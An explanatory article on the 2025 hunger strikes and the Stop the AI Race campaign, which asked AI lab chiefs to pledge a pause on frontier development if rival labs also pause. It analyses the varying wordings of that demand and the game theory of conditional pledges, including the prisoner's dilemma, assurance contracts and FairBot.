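# Asking AI lab chiefs to promise a pause if rival labs also pause

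## The hunger strikes of September 2025 and the race they opposed

A conditional pledge is a public promise by an AI company to pause work on its most advanced models if the other major companies also pause. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, brought the idea to wider notice in September 2025, when he went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices and asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to make such a pledge. In 2026 Stop the AI Race, a group that Trazzi leads, made the same demand of the heads of other AI companies at marches in San Francisco.

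Frontier labs are companies that train frontier models, which are AI models that match or surpass the most capable ones built so far. The labs most relevant here are Google DeepMind (which makes Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Elon Musk's xAI, which some 2026 reports call SpaceXAI. They are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a still theoretical form of AI that would reason as well as people do.

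The activists use "pause" to mean that labs stop training larger and more capable models. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, which draws on the San Francisco Chronicle, reports that under the proposal from Trazzi's group, people would keep using existing systems, while researchers who now work on raw capability would move to narrower applications and to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. A unilateral pause is one that a lab makes regardless of what its rivals do.

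### Why the labs say they cannot stop alone

Hassabis, a Nobel laureate, co-founded DeepMind and was running it when the strikes began. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which he and other former OpenAI executives founded in 2021. Both men have signed a warning that AI might cause human extinction, yet they continue to build it.

The usual argument against pausing alone is that if Anthropic, for example, stopped training new models tomorrow, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI would carry on, and Anthropic would start losing customers and researchers to them. If the danger lies in the technology, it would still arrive, perhaps a little later, and from a company whose safety work Anthropic trusts less than its own. The pause would therefore do Anthropic a lot of harm and achieve very little. The head of every other lab can reason the same way, so nobody stops.

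Both the companies and their leading critic, Trazzi, make this argument. "The problem is they can't stop the race, unless other people stop," Trazzi told marchers in July 2026, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a post from Anthropic's research institute that raises the same worry, that a bad actor might use a coordinated slowdown "to jump ahead in secret".

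Even if the argument is right, it excuses a lab for continuing only while the others continue. A chief executive who really believes it should be willing to say he would stop if they did, and Trazzi's demand is an attempt to get him to say so.

### The two statements of 2023

The idea of pausing had reached the public two years before the strikes. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Gadget Review's *Protesters Target Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Literally Starving Themselves* gives an early count of over 1,100 technology experts as signatories, and the list later grew to tens of thousands. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, signed it, as did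 Musk, who launched xAI the same year. Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman did not sign, and no frontier lab paused training for six months.

The letter did lead to a movement, PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) traces the group's name to the letter and reports that the Future of Life Institute is now its largest single funder. PauseAI wants governments to sign a treaty that pauses training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control.

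Also in May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the lab chiefs signed. Waite (2025), in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*, names Hassabis among the signatories, and The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* names Amodei. Altman signed too, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize.

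That sentence committed nobody to anything, which is probably part of why it collected such signatures. The three executives had endorsed the warning but had not signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. The strikers relied heavily on this. Denys Sheremet, who fasted in London, told Waite that Hassabis "has said that everyone might die" and that a person who says so should act accordingly. As a paraphrase of the 2023 sentence, this is a bit strong, but not wildly so, because people don't rank a risk with nuclear war unless they think it could happen.

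### Guido Reichstadter outside Anthropic

The first striker was Guido Reichstadter, aged 45, who had owned a jewellery business in Florida. Zhou (2025), in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*, reports that Reichstadter gave up a 20-year career and moved to San Francisco in 2022 to warn people about advanced AI. He had already fasted for two weeks in April 2022 to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency.

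Reichstadter had once belonged to PauseAI's circle. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman that she "kicked them out", meaning Reichstadter and an ally, Sam Kirchner, because they favoured civil disobedience that would break the law. In 2024 the two founded Stop AI. Their quarrel with PauseAI was also about the goal. In *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, an interview from the middle of his fast, Reichstadter explained that Stop AI holds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to be too dangerous ever to build, whereas PauseAI opposes building it until someone can do so safely. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) likewise gives Stop AI's aim as a permanent and binding international ban. (Stop AI has since said that it removed both founders in 2025.)

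He ate his last meal, chicken and pasta, on 31 August 2025. The next day he put a folding chair and a chalkboard outside Anthropic's building on Howard Street and handed the lobby's security guard a letter for Amodei. According to RealClearBooks' *Inside the AI Resistance* (2026), the board read "Hunger Strike Day 1". From then on he took water, electrolytes and vitamins. PauseAI wrote that he announced his third day on Thursday 4 September, which would imply a start on the 2nd, but the San Francisco Standard dates that announcement to the 3rd, which fits a start on the 1st. The time difference may explain the discrepancy, because he posted from California, where the date is behind Europe's for part of each day.

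Reichstadter asked Anthropic to stop, and he didn't make that conditional on OpenAI or Google stopping too. "I asked him to stop developing that technology," he said of his letter to Amodei in Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025), and to do everything in his power to end the race. He also wanted Anthropic to use its resources to negotiate an international halt to the race, and Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. Reichstadter knew the labs were racing each other but didn't accept that as an excuse. "None of these companies have a right to do what they're doing," he told Futurism on the ninth day.

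Two weeks into the strike, Anthropic had not responded publicly, and Reichstadter was telling reporters that he would stay until Amodei agreed to meet him. Anthropic went on building Claude. Futurism reports that the strike lasted 30 days, which takes it to the end of September, but gives no reason why it ended.

### Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet outside Google DeepMind

Trazzi was a 29-year-old from France. He had studied computer science and AI in Paris, spent time at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and worked as an engineer before he began making short videos about AI policy. In an essay for Business Insider, *I'm on hunger strike* (2025), he wrote that he was frightened by the prospect of an AI vastly better than any human at engineering viruses or other weapons, and that he thought it more likely than not before 2030.

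Trazzi began on Friday 5 September, saying he had come to support Reichstadter. Remmelt (2025) reposted his opening statement in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*. Trazzi wanted Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so, and this condition is the most important difference between his request and Reichstadter's. He insisted in his essay that he wasn't asking one lab to halt unilaterally. DeepMind could have granted his request in full and continued training new models until its rivals agreed to halt.

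Newspapers have tended to conflate the two demands. The San Francisco Standard wrote that Trazzi, "like Reichstadter", wanted a halt if other companies paused as well, though the same article lists Reichstadter's demands without that condition. The confusion is understandable, since both men were on hunger strike outside AI companies in the same week and quoted the same experts. But Reichstadter rejected the labs' argument against stopping alone, while Trazzi took it at face value and asked Hassabis to commit to pausing if other labs did.

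Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam and joined on Sunday 7 September, Trazzi's third day. He had dropped out of a master's degree in AI before finishing his thesis because he had decided, he told Waite, that "the main problem is not technical". Pulse's *AI Safety Activists Launch Hunger Strike at Google DeepMind* gives his age as 25 and reports that he led the strike from 5 September, with Trazzi joining him briefly. But Trazzi's post announcing his own strike is dated 5 September, and both PauseAI and Waite say Sheremet arrived two days later.

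The two men sat in camping chairs facing DeepMind's lobby. Waite, who visited on the fourth day, found Trazzi hungry and tired from the stairs but cheerful about the attention. Several researchers from DeepMind and from Meta's nearby offices had stopped to talk, and many more had walked past with their eyes on the floor. Trazzi later said that some DeepMind employees had supported the protest internally. His account appears in *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (Trazzi, 2026), the post with which he released a 22-minute documentary about the strike.

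Trazzi announced on Thursday 11 September that he was ending his fast after a week. He had fainted, and two doctors had advised him to eat. Sheremet, who had planned to fast for one to three weeks unless Google acted sooner, was still fasting on Saturday 13 September, when a Standard reporter listened in on a video call between him and Reichstadter. Reichstadter coached him on nutrition, then told him the story of Sodom, which God agrees to spare if Abraham can find ten righteous people there, and said, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic."

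No organisation ran the strikes. PauseAI said it was not behind them and that the three strikers were acting on their own behalf. It admitted some doubt about which tactics work but praised the strikers' willingness to suffer for the cause.

### From hunger strike to marches

Trazzi next built a campaign, Stop the AI Race, around his demand. It held its first San Francisco march on Saturday 21 March 2026, going from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI to call on their chief executives to commit publicly to a conditional pause. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reports Trazzi's view that a pause would become enforceable once all of them had agreed to the condition. Reichstadter, who wanted an unconditional stop, also marched. Campbell counted dozens of protesters, while Trazzi claimed nearly 200 and called the march the biggest AI safety protest in US history.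 Futurism repeated Trazzi's figure but left out the condition, reporting that the crowd wanted "a complete stop to AI development".

The group had planned its second march for 27 June, according to Stop The AI Race's event page, but held it on Saturday 11 July. This time the crowd walked from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, put the turnout at "hundreds". Hindustan Times, again citing the Chronicle, said over 200, and Financial Express said about 400. Sloan, who marched, guessed "low hundreds". Even the lowest of these figures is higher than Trazzi's own count for March, so the second march was very likely larger. Sloan wrote that he would have stayed at home if the protest had been against AI in general, but he went because the organisers had a single objective that the companies could conceivably meet.

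A third march, on 17 September 2026, was much smaller. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people, while Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported dozens. The marchers walked from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to City Hall. By then they were asking for far more than a promise from chief executives: a global treaty to limit advanced AI, a local state of emergency, and the resignation of employees at both companies.

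## What exactly the lab chiefs were asked to promise

Trazzi and his group worded the demand in at least eight ways between September 2025 and July 2026, and a lab could keep the promise under one wording while breaking it under another.

Trazzi's opening statement, which Remmelt reposted, was about halting development. Two days later he told Business Insider that he wanted Hassabis to promise to stop releasing frontier models if the other labs did the same. His essay for the same outlet, on the fourth day of his fast, was also about releases, but it required only that the other companies agree. On the fifth day he again asked about development. Waite reproduced his post from that day and quoted his open letter to Hassabis, which also mentioned Chinese companies.

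Stop the AI Race published two texts for its first San Francisco march. In the earlier one, written in February 2026, the group wanted independent auditors to ensure that labs complied (Stop The AI Race, 2026). It left the auditors out of the later one. For July, it chose the sentence that Sloan copied into his report and that Financial Express found on the group's website.

| Text | What the lab would stop | Which other labs count | What those labs must do | Source |
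|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening statement, 5 September 2025 | Developing frontier models | "all the other major AI companies" | "agree to do so" | Remmelt |
| Remark to a reporter, third day of the fast | Releasing frontier models | "the other frontier AI labs" | "also stop doing so" | Business Insider |
| Essay, fourth day | Releasing frontier models | "the other leading AI companies" | "agree to the same" | Trazzi |
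| Post on X, 9 September 2025 | Developing frontier models | "all the other major AI companies" | "do the same" | Waite |
| Open letter, September 2025 | Developing frontier models | Major companies "in the West and China" | "do the same" | Waite |
| March event, earlier text | Developing frontier models | "every other lab in the world" | "credibly" do the same, with independent auditors | Stop The AI Race |
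| March event, later text | Developing frontier AI | "every other lab" | Do the same | Stop The AI Race |
| July 2026 | Developing frontier models | "every other major lab in the world" | "credibly" do the same | Sloan |

It would be unfair to read these statements as strictly as a contract, because Trazzi was talking to reporters while on hunger strike and probably meant much the same thing each time. But any promise would have needed specific wording, and Hassabis could have chosen whichever version suited him.

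A complete conditional pledge has to specify at least six things: what the lab will stop doing, what event obliges it to stop (the trigger), which other labs count, what proof is enough, how long the pause lasts and what ends it, and how firmly the chief executive is committing the company.

### Training and releasing

Training is the long computation that produces a model, and release is when customers get to use it. A lab usually trains a model months before releasing it and can use it internally in between.

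The promise as Trazzi put it to Business Insider covered only the release of models. If Hassabis had made that promise and every other frontier lab had then stopped releasing models, DeepMind would have had to stop releasing them too. But it could still have finished training the next Gemini internally, used it to write code and design experiments, and begun training its successor. Under the opening statement's wording, DeepMind would have been in breach for as long as that training continued.

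Under the release version, every lab could keep the promise by holding its new models off the market, while still racing to develop better ones privately.

In his essay, Trazzi located "the real danger" at the point where AI can automate its own research and development. A lab can reach that point with a model it never releases, so the essay's demand would have permitted what he most feared. A ban on releases has the advantages that outsiders can easily see a release and that a lab that can't sell new models has less money and less reason to train them. But the ban is the weaker promise for stopping dangerous work inside a lab.

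The 2026 texts all concern development, which is better but still leaves some questions open. They don't make clear whether a lab that finished training a model the day before the pause could release it the week after. In July, according to Hindustan Times, the group wanted to stop the training of "larger, more capable models". Labs can make a model more capable without making it larger, for example by training it further on hard problems or giving it better tools, and it is unclear from the July wording whether they would have to stop doing that. It is also unclear what a lab in fourth place would have to do. If "frontier" means the level of the best existing model, that lab could keep training until it caught up.

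### Agreeing and stopping

The condition for pausing changed from the other companies agreeing to halt, in the opening statement, to their actually halting, in the open letter and all the later texts.

If the heads of all DeepMind's rivals announced that they agreed to halt, a promise triggered by agreement would require Hassabis to halt immediately. If the promise were triggered only when the others actually stopped, he could keep training for as long as any of them did.

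The campaign hasn't been consistent about whether the promise depends on rival labs pausing or only agreeing to pause. The event page for the March demand made the promise depend on what the labs did, but exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* (2026) described it as a promise to pause if every other major lab "agrees to pause development". The same article quotes Trazzi as saying, "Once we have everyone agreeing on this conditional pause… we can enforce this," which sounds as if the labs would all agree before any of them stopped.

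The demand can also be read as making the promises themselves the trigger for the pause. A comment on a supporter's post, *You should come to the AI protest*, favours treating it as a "self-ratifying commitment", which presumably means that the pledges take effect once every major lab has made them. No lab would then have to wait for a rival to stop first. This reading is attractive, but a lab chief who only repeated the words on the event page would not have made that promise.

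*Coordinated Pausing*, a Centre for the Governance of AI paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a quite different trigger for a pause, namely evidence of danger. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model failed, its developer would pause certain research and development, and the other developers would learn of the failure and pause too.

Trazzi's pledge requires no such evidence, so it could start a pause before anyone had built a dangerous model. That is an advantage if the tests are unreliable. But if even one rival kept going, the pledge would leave every lab free to continue, even after one of them had built a dangerous model.

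### Which labs count

Each lab added to the list can release all the others from their promise by refusing to stop. If five rivals each had an 80% chance of stopping and decided independently, the chance that all five would stop would be about 33%. With ten rivals, it would be about 11%. Labs watch each other closely, so their decisions wouldn't be independent, but the promise still gets weaker as the list gets longer.

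Read literally, the two March texts go furthest in this direction. Both make the promise depend on "every other lab", so Google wouldn't have to pause if a start-up with a dozen employees carried on. The organisers surely didn't intend that, and elsewhere in the later text they wrote of "every other major AI company in the world". None of these texts defines "major", so it is unclear which companies would have to pause for the promise to apply.

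A list of labs can also be too short. In his essay, Trazzi suggested that "real restraint" would become possible if the leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all committed. That leaves out xAI, Meta and every Chinese company, so a chief executive who worries about being overtaken would be unlikely to stop on those terms. In his open letter from the same week, Trazzi dealt with this objection by including China. Stop the AI Race later said the condition in the request to Hassabis covered every other lab in the world, including those in China and the US, which is broader than anything Trazzi had said in his opening statement.

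*Michael Trazzi's quick takes* gives another wording of the condition, for a 2026 event called The AI Protest: "every other major AI company (and China)". A country can't stop training models the way a company can, so "China" must mean either the Chinese labs, which would have to be named, or the Chinese government. If it means the government, the condition depends on a decision by a state, and chief executives can't meet it by themselves.

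A complete pledge would name the rival companies that have to pause, so that a lab couldn't use some obscure competitor as an excuse to continue. It would also include a rule for adding companies, so that the list wouldn't leave out a dangerous newcomer.

### What counts as proof

Trazzi's September 2025 wordings include no standard for proving that the other labs had stopped. If Hassabis had made the promise and the other labs had then announced that they had stopped, nobody would have had an agreed way to decide whether to believe them.

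Stop the AI Race closed this gap in February 2026 and then partly reopened it. In its earlier text, every other lab had to stop "credibly", with independent auditors ensuring compliance. The later text omits both "credibly" and the auditors, perhaps only for brevity. In July, Stop the AI Race restored "credibly" but not the auditors.

The word "credibly" helps a little, since it means a rival's press release isn't enough. But the July sentence doesn't specify who has to find the evidence credible. If each lab judges its rivals for itself, a chief executive who doesn't want to pause can always claim to doubt the evidence, and no one could show that he was lying. An auditor whose finding binds every lab would prevent this, so the February text, which the group used for the shortest time, is probably the strongest version of the demand.

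### How long the pause would last

The 2023 open letter asked for a pause of at least six months. None of the eight texts in the table specifies a length. In 2025 Trazzi generally spoke of a "halt", which might be permanent. In 2026 his group preferred "pause", which implies that work will resume.

Before the march in March, SFist (2026) complained that the organisers were not explicit about what they wanted to accomplish during a pause. The complaint is fair, because it is hard to say when a pause should end without saying what it is for. By July the group had at least partly answered it, saying that researchers would move to alignment and narrower applications during the pause.

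The organisers of the September 2026 march did give an end point. Africanews reports that they wanted a pause until stronger safeguards and international rules were in place. Either condition could take a very long time to meet. Someone would have to judge when the safeguards were strong enough, and if governments never agreed on rules, the pause would never end.

The campaign's wordings also leave open what happens if one lab resumes. The natural reading is that the others may then resume too, since each promised to pause only if all the rest did. A lab that wanted to resume might therefore accuse a rival of already doing so, and without an agreed way to check, a rumour could end the whole pause.

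### How firmly the chief executive commits

In the opening statement, Trazzi wanted Hassabis to announce that DeepMind "will halt". In the open letter, he asked only for a statement that it "would agree to halt", which is a promise to make an agreement later. On its event page for March 2026, his group demanded that chief executives "publicly commit", but it also reduced the request to asking whether they would pause if every other major AI company paused. A chief executive can answer yes as a prediction about himself, then change his mind a month later without breaking a promise.

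Trazzi later became stricter, objecting in his quick takes that a chief executive who "expects" to pause hasn't committed to it. He is right, although his own group had invited that sort of answer with the question on its page.

A pledge that filled all these gaps would be much too long for a placard. It might read something like this:

> Google DeepMind will suspend all training of models more capable than its current best on the day that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek have all signed this undertaking. An independent auditor with access to every signatory's data centres will report each month. The suspension ends after two years, or earlier if the auditor finds that a signatory has resumed training.

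Almost every detail here is open to dispute, including the two years and the choice of those five companies. But once the companies had signed it, an outsider could tell whether DeepMind was keeping its promise, which no one could have done with the sentence Trazzi took to London.

### Why Trazzi asked for so little

Trazzi, who was on hunger strike, kept the request small deliberately. He told Waite that he had looked for something that would make the world better but that Hassabis might also "actually do, or agree to, in the next couple of weeks". A chief executive can make a statement in an afternoon, but an audited agreement among a dozen companies would take longer to negotiate than a person can go without food.

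He also stressed that the promise would not stop AI development the next day. "A lot of people have misinterpreted this," he told Waite. Because DeepMind would not have had to stop anything at first, the request was easier to grant than a demand for an immediate halt. But rivals could also easily ignore a promise that had no immediate effect.

Trazzi hoped that Hassabis would make the statement first, the heads of other labs would follow, and their statements would become the basis for a coordinated halt, ideally with an international agreement to enforce it. If enough lab chiefs made the statement in public, he told Business Insider, "then you get global coordination around a pause".

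That "then" leaves out most of the work of arranging a pause. Public statements might show each lab that the others were willing, but someone would still have to turn those statements into specific terms, and Trazzi's account doesn't identify who. Some of his supporters acknowledge this. *You should come to the AI protest* concedes that "the hard work of operationalizing" a pause remains to be done, and argues that public pressure will get people to do it faster and more seriously.

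It is reasonable to get chief executives to accept the idea of a joint pause before negotiating the details, because those who reject the idea won't spend months haggling over auditors. But a loosely worded promise lets a chief executive take credit for accepting it while putting off every difficult term, perhaps indefinitely. There is a separate dispute over whether the protesters should have asked for something else altogether.

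### Reichstadter's different demand

Reichstadter's demand of Anthropic avoids these drafting problems because he attached no condition to it. He called on the company's management, directors and employees to stop "immediately" and to repair the harm they had already done. He also pressed for an international halt and an explanation from Amodei. He told Futurism's *Defiance AI-o* that his goal was "to either stop work, or receive an explanation", so an honest answer from Amodei would apparently have at least partly met that goal even if Anthropic had carried on. He did not oppose every kind of AI, and told Business Insider, "I think great things could be done with very limited systems."

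If both chief executives had agreed, Anthropic would have had to cancel its frontier training regardless of what OpenAI did, while DeepMind would only have had to publish a one-sentence statement.

Reporters have confused the two demands. The San Francisco Standard added a condition to Reichstadter's demand, and Business Insider dropped the condition from Trazzi's. Business Insider wrote in its summary that both men "are demanding AI companies halt AI development", although it quoted each of them correctly further down. In the summary above Trazzi's own essay, he urges Hassabis "to halt new model releases", again without the condition. Ten months later, Financial Express still described his fast as a demand for a freeze on AI development.

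Trazzi bears a little of the responsibility for the confusion between his request and Reichstadter's. He modelled his opening statement on Reichstadter's, and before addressing Hassabis he called on everyone at DeepMind "to do everything in their power to stop the race". The conditional request comes in the next sentence, after the words "More concretely", so anyone who stopped reading before it would have thought that the two men wanted the same thing. Trazzi's group has since added to the confusion by becoming a partner in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, planned for 20 October 2026, whose slogan is "Freeze AI Now".

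The letter that Reichstadter left for Amodei in September 2025 asked for an unconditional stop, so his silence that month was not a refusal to make a conditional pledge. Trazzi mentioned Anthropic in his essay as one of the companies whose leaders should commit, but he addressed the demand to Hassabis.

Campaigners seem to have first publicly put the conditional demand to Amodei in February 2026. PauseAI (2026) reports that marchers in London that month called on the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to support a pause "in principle", as it said Hassabis already had. Stop the AI Race also named Amodei in an announcement it wrote that month, which explained a pause in principle as a commitment to stop if every other lab credibly did so. On 21 March marchers marched to Anthropic with the demand and put it to Altman and Musk the same afternoon, so Trazzi was now asking several rivals to make the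 promise at once.

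## Whether "I will stop if you stop" makes sense when everyone says it

If DeepMind promises to pause if Anthropic does, and Anthropic promises to pause if DeepMind does, the promises seem circular because each lab is waiting for the other. Both labs could keep their promises by pausing together, but they could also keep them by carrying on as before.

### Two ways to keep the same promises

Let x₁ be 1 if the first lab pauses and 0 if it keeps training, and define x₂, x₃ and so on in the same way for the other labs. A product of ones and zeros equals 1 only when every factor is 1. So if a lab pauses exactly when all its rivals pause, its x equals the product of theirs.

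With two labs, the rules are x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = x₁. Both labs pausing satisfies them, and so does neither pausing. With three labs, the rules are:

- x₁ = x₂ × x₃
- x₂ = x₁ × x₃
- x₃ = x₁ × x₂

If the first lab pauses, x₂ × x₃ must equal 1, so the other two have paused as well. The same reasoning applies to each lab, so if any lab pauses, they all do. The only alternative is that no lab pauses, which also fits the rules because 0 = 0 × 0. The argument is the same for any larger number of labs.

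Suppose one lab never pauses, whatever the others do. Its zero makes every rival's product zero, so every rival keeps training, and "none pause" is the only outcome left.

(The rules are a little stricter than the promise itself, which obliges a lab to pause when its rivals do but doesn't forbid it to pause sooner. They describe a lab that pauses only when it has to, which is presumably how a lab worried about being overtaken would behave.)

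Conditional pledges to pause don't contradict each other, though some conditional promises do. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise an item at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other.

Lab chiefs' promises to pause if the others do are consistent with one another, but they don't start a pause. Every frontier lab is training now, so each chief executive could keep going because the others are, and this could continue for years without anyone breaking a promise.

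### Signatures and start dates

Labs can avoid this problem by making each lab's pause depend on something other than its rivals' pauses. Suppose they all receive the same document, which requires every signatory to pause once all the labs have signed. A lab can sign while its rivals are still training, so no lab has to stop first. Once the last lab signs, the document unambiguously requires all of them to pause.

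Such an agreement, which requires each party to act only if enough others have signed, is called an assurance contract. Trazzi's demand amounts to one on the "self-ratifying" reading, but not if each lab promises to stop only once the others have stopped. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their coordinated pausing scheme, including a similar arrangement in which developers would agree together in advance to pause under certain conditions.

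Kalai and colleagues make this repair in general terms. In their model, each player's commitment depends on the other player's commitment, not on the action that results from it. They illustrate it with a divorce in which each spouse can hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards tough ones. The lawyers know each other's types, so two flexible lawyers can cooperate without waiting to see who will do so first. A spouse who hires a flexible lawyer never does worse than one who hires a tough one, and sometimes does better.

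A common start date also helps, though less than signatures do. If every lab promised to pause at noon on 1 March provided the others paused then too, they could all keep training without breaking their promises. But everyone would know when to expect the pause, and a lab still training after noon would stand out. The best arrangement probably uses signatures to determine whether the labs must pause and a date to determine when.

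The labs would also have to sign the same document. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of possible contracts. The sale goes through only if both sign the same one, and without talking first they would be lucky to pick it. Informal statements can therefore help the labs settle on one text, even when they are cheap talk (statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker and do not bind him). Trazzi's group had circulated so many wordings that the labs would have needed to discuss which one to sign.

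### How a pledge changes a rival's choice

Labs' promises can be consistent with one another even if the labs have no interest in making them. Whether a lab gains from a conditional pledge depends on how it ranks the possible outcomes, as a small example with two labs shows. The first number in each cell is how good the outcome is for lab A, and the second is how good it is for lab B.

| | B pauses | B races |
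|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both labs prefer a joint pause (3 each) to a joint race (1 each). But suppose they choose separately. If A pauses, B gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If A races, B gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. B does better by racing whatever A does. The same is true for A, so both race and get 1 each, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

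A unilateral pause by A doesn't help, because B gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. B therefore races and A gets 0, which is the labs' argument against stopping alone.

Now suppose that A makes a conditional pledge, that B believes it, and that it takes effect instantly. B can no longer get 4 by racing while A pauses, because A will resume as soon as B does. If B races, both race and B gets 1. If B pauses, both pause and B gets 3, so B should pause.

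B doesn't have to promise anything for this to work, and A never risks being the only lab to pause. That is a strong argument for Trazzi's decision to start with one chief executive, but it depends heavily on B believing A's promise and on A reacting instantly. Once B had stopped, A would be tempted to break its promise and get 4 instead of 3, so B would want to know whether anything bound A to keep it. And if A took months to notice that B was cheating, B would get 4 in the meantime.

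The argument is also weaker with more than two labs. Suppose A has made the pledge but a third lab, C, has promised nothing and is still racing. A will keep going as long as C does, so B can't bring about a joint pause by stopping and has no reason to stop. B faces the simple choice between 1 and 3 only when every other lab has made a pledge that B believes. The first pledge in a group of seven labs may encourage others to make theirs, but it doesn't by itself make pausing the better choice for any of them.

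### Which game the labs are in

The result changes if a lab racing alone gets 2 instead of 4. If A pauses, B now prefers to pause, which gets it 3 rather than 2. If A races, B still prefers to race, which gets it 1 rather than 0. Both labs pausing is stable, and so is both racing. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each lab lacks assurance that the other will pause.

The two games differ in how confident a lab must be that its rival will pause. Let p be the probability that the rival pauses. In either game, a lab that pauses has an expected payoff of 3p. In the assurance game, a lab that races can expect 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so it should pause if p is more than one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab that races can expect 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. This is always 1 more than it can expect from pausing, so it should race whatever the value of p.

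A conditional pledge therefore only has to reassure the other lab in the assurance game, and a sincere public statement might do that. But even in this game, a lab that meant to race would have a motive to make the same statement, because it would get 2 instead of 1 if its rival paused.

People at the labs generally describe something like the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the term and reports on *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition signed in 2026 by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The signatories accepted that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Altman told reporters that pacing development as models become more capable was "in everyone's interest".

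But these statements don't establish which game the labs are in. In both games, a lab that pauses alone gets 0, and every lab does better in a joint pause than in a joint race. It is a prisoner's dilemma only if a lab would also rather race while all its rivals pause than join them. Chief executives don't usually say that in public, and it would fit poorly with the warning about extinction that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed. A chief executive who thinks advanced AI may kill everyone, whichever company builds it, might well give racing alone a 2, while one who trusts his own company to build it safely and make a fortune from it would give it a 4.

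Lab chiefs probably differ on whether they would rather pause together or race while the other lab pauses, and one who would rather race is enough to spoil a voluntary pause. If A would be content with a joint pause but B would rather race alone, B races whatever A does, and A then races too. A pledge that both labs believe and that takes effect at once would work whichever they prefer, so it is safer to design the promise for the prisoner's dilemma, in which both would rather race alone.

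### Promises that can read each other

Conditional promises interest game theorists because they seem to allow cooperation without an outside authority. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) examined whether this is possible by having each player submit a computer program to act for them. Each program can read the others' text, and then either cooperates (here, pauses) or defects (races).

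His solution to the prisoner's dilemma is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both cooperate and each gets 3 in the example above. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz pointed out that this gives an exact meaning to "I will cooperate if you will cooperate", and he extended the result to any number of players.

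The method's weakness is that it needs identical texts. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment to one of the two programs. The comment doesn't change what the program does, but the texts no longer match, so both programs defect. Labs could fail in the same way if Hassabis promised to stop "developing" frontier models, Altman promised to stop "training" them, and each pledge took effect only if the other used exactly the same words. Neither lab would then pause.

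Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) found a way to avoid this problem in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their program, FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The opponent's code can be quite different from FairBot's, as long as FairBot can prove what the opponent will do.

It is hard to guess what happens when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each is trying to prove something about the other, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look possible, just as "all pause" and "none pause" both satisfied the labs' rules. In fact they cooperate. The proof, which Vladimir Slepnev found first, rests on Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic: if a system of arithmetic can prove that a statement is true provided that a proof of it exists, then the system can prove the statement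 outright. The steps are:

1. Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other one does.
2. So if there were a proof that both cooperate, both would cooperate.
3. The system can prove step 2, because it follows from how the programs work.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both cooperate.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

A FairBot searches only for a proof that the other will cooperate, and it defects only if it finds none. When FairBots face each other, that search succeeds, so they don't both defect. A lab following the same rule would pause once it had conclusive grounds to expect its rivals to pause, without first having to see them stop.

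FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, so in a prisoner's dilemma it gets a payoff of 3 when defecting would earn 4. Barasz and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators. A lab that behaved like PrudentBot would join a conditional pause but keep training if a rival made the unilateral pause that Reichstadter wanted.

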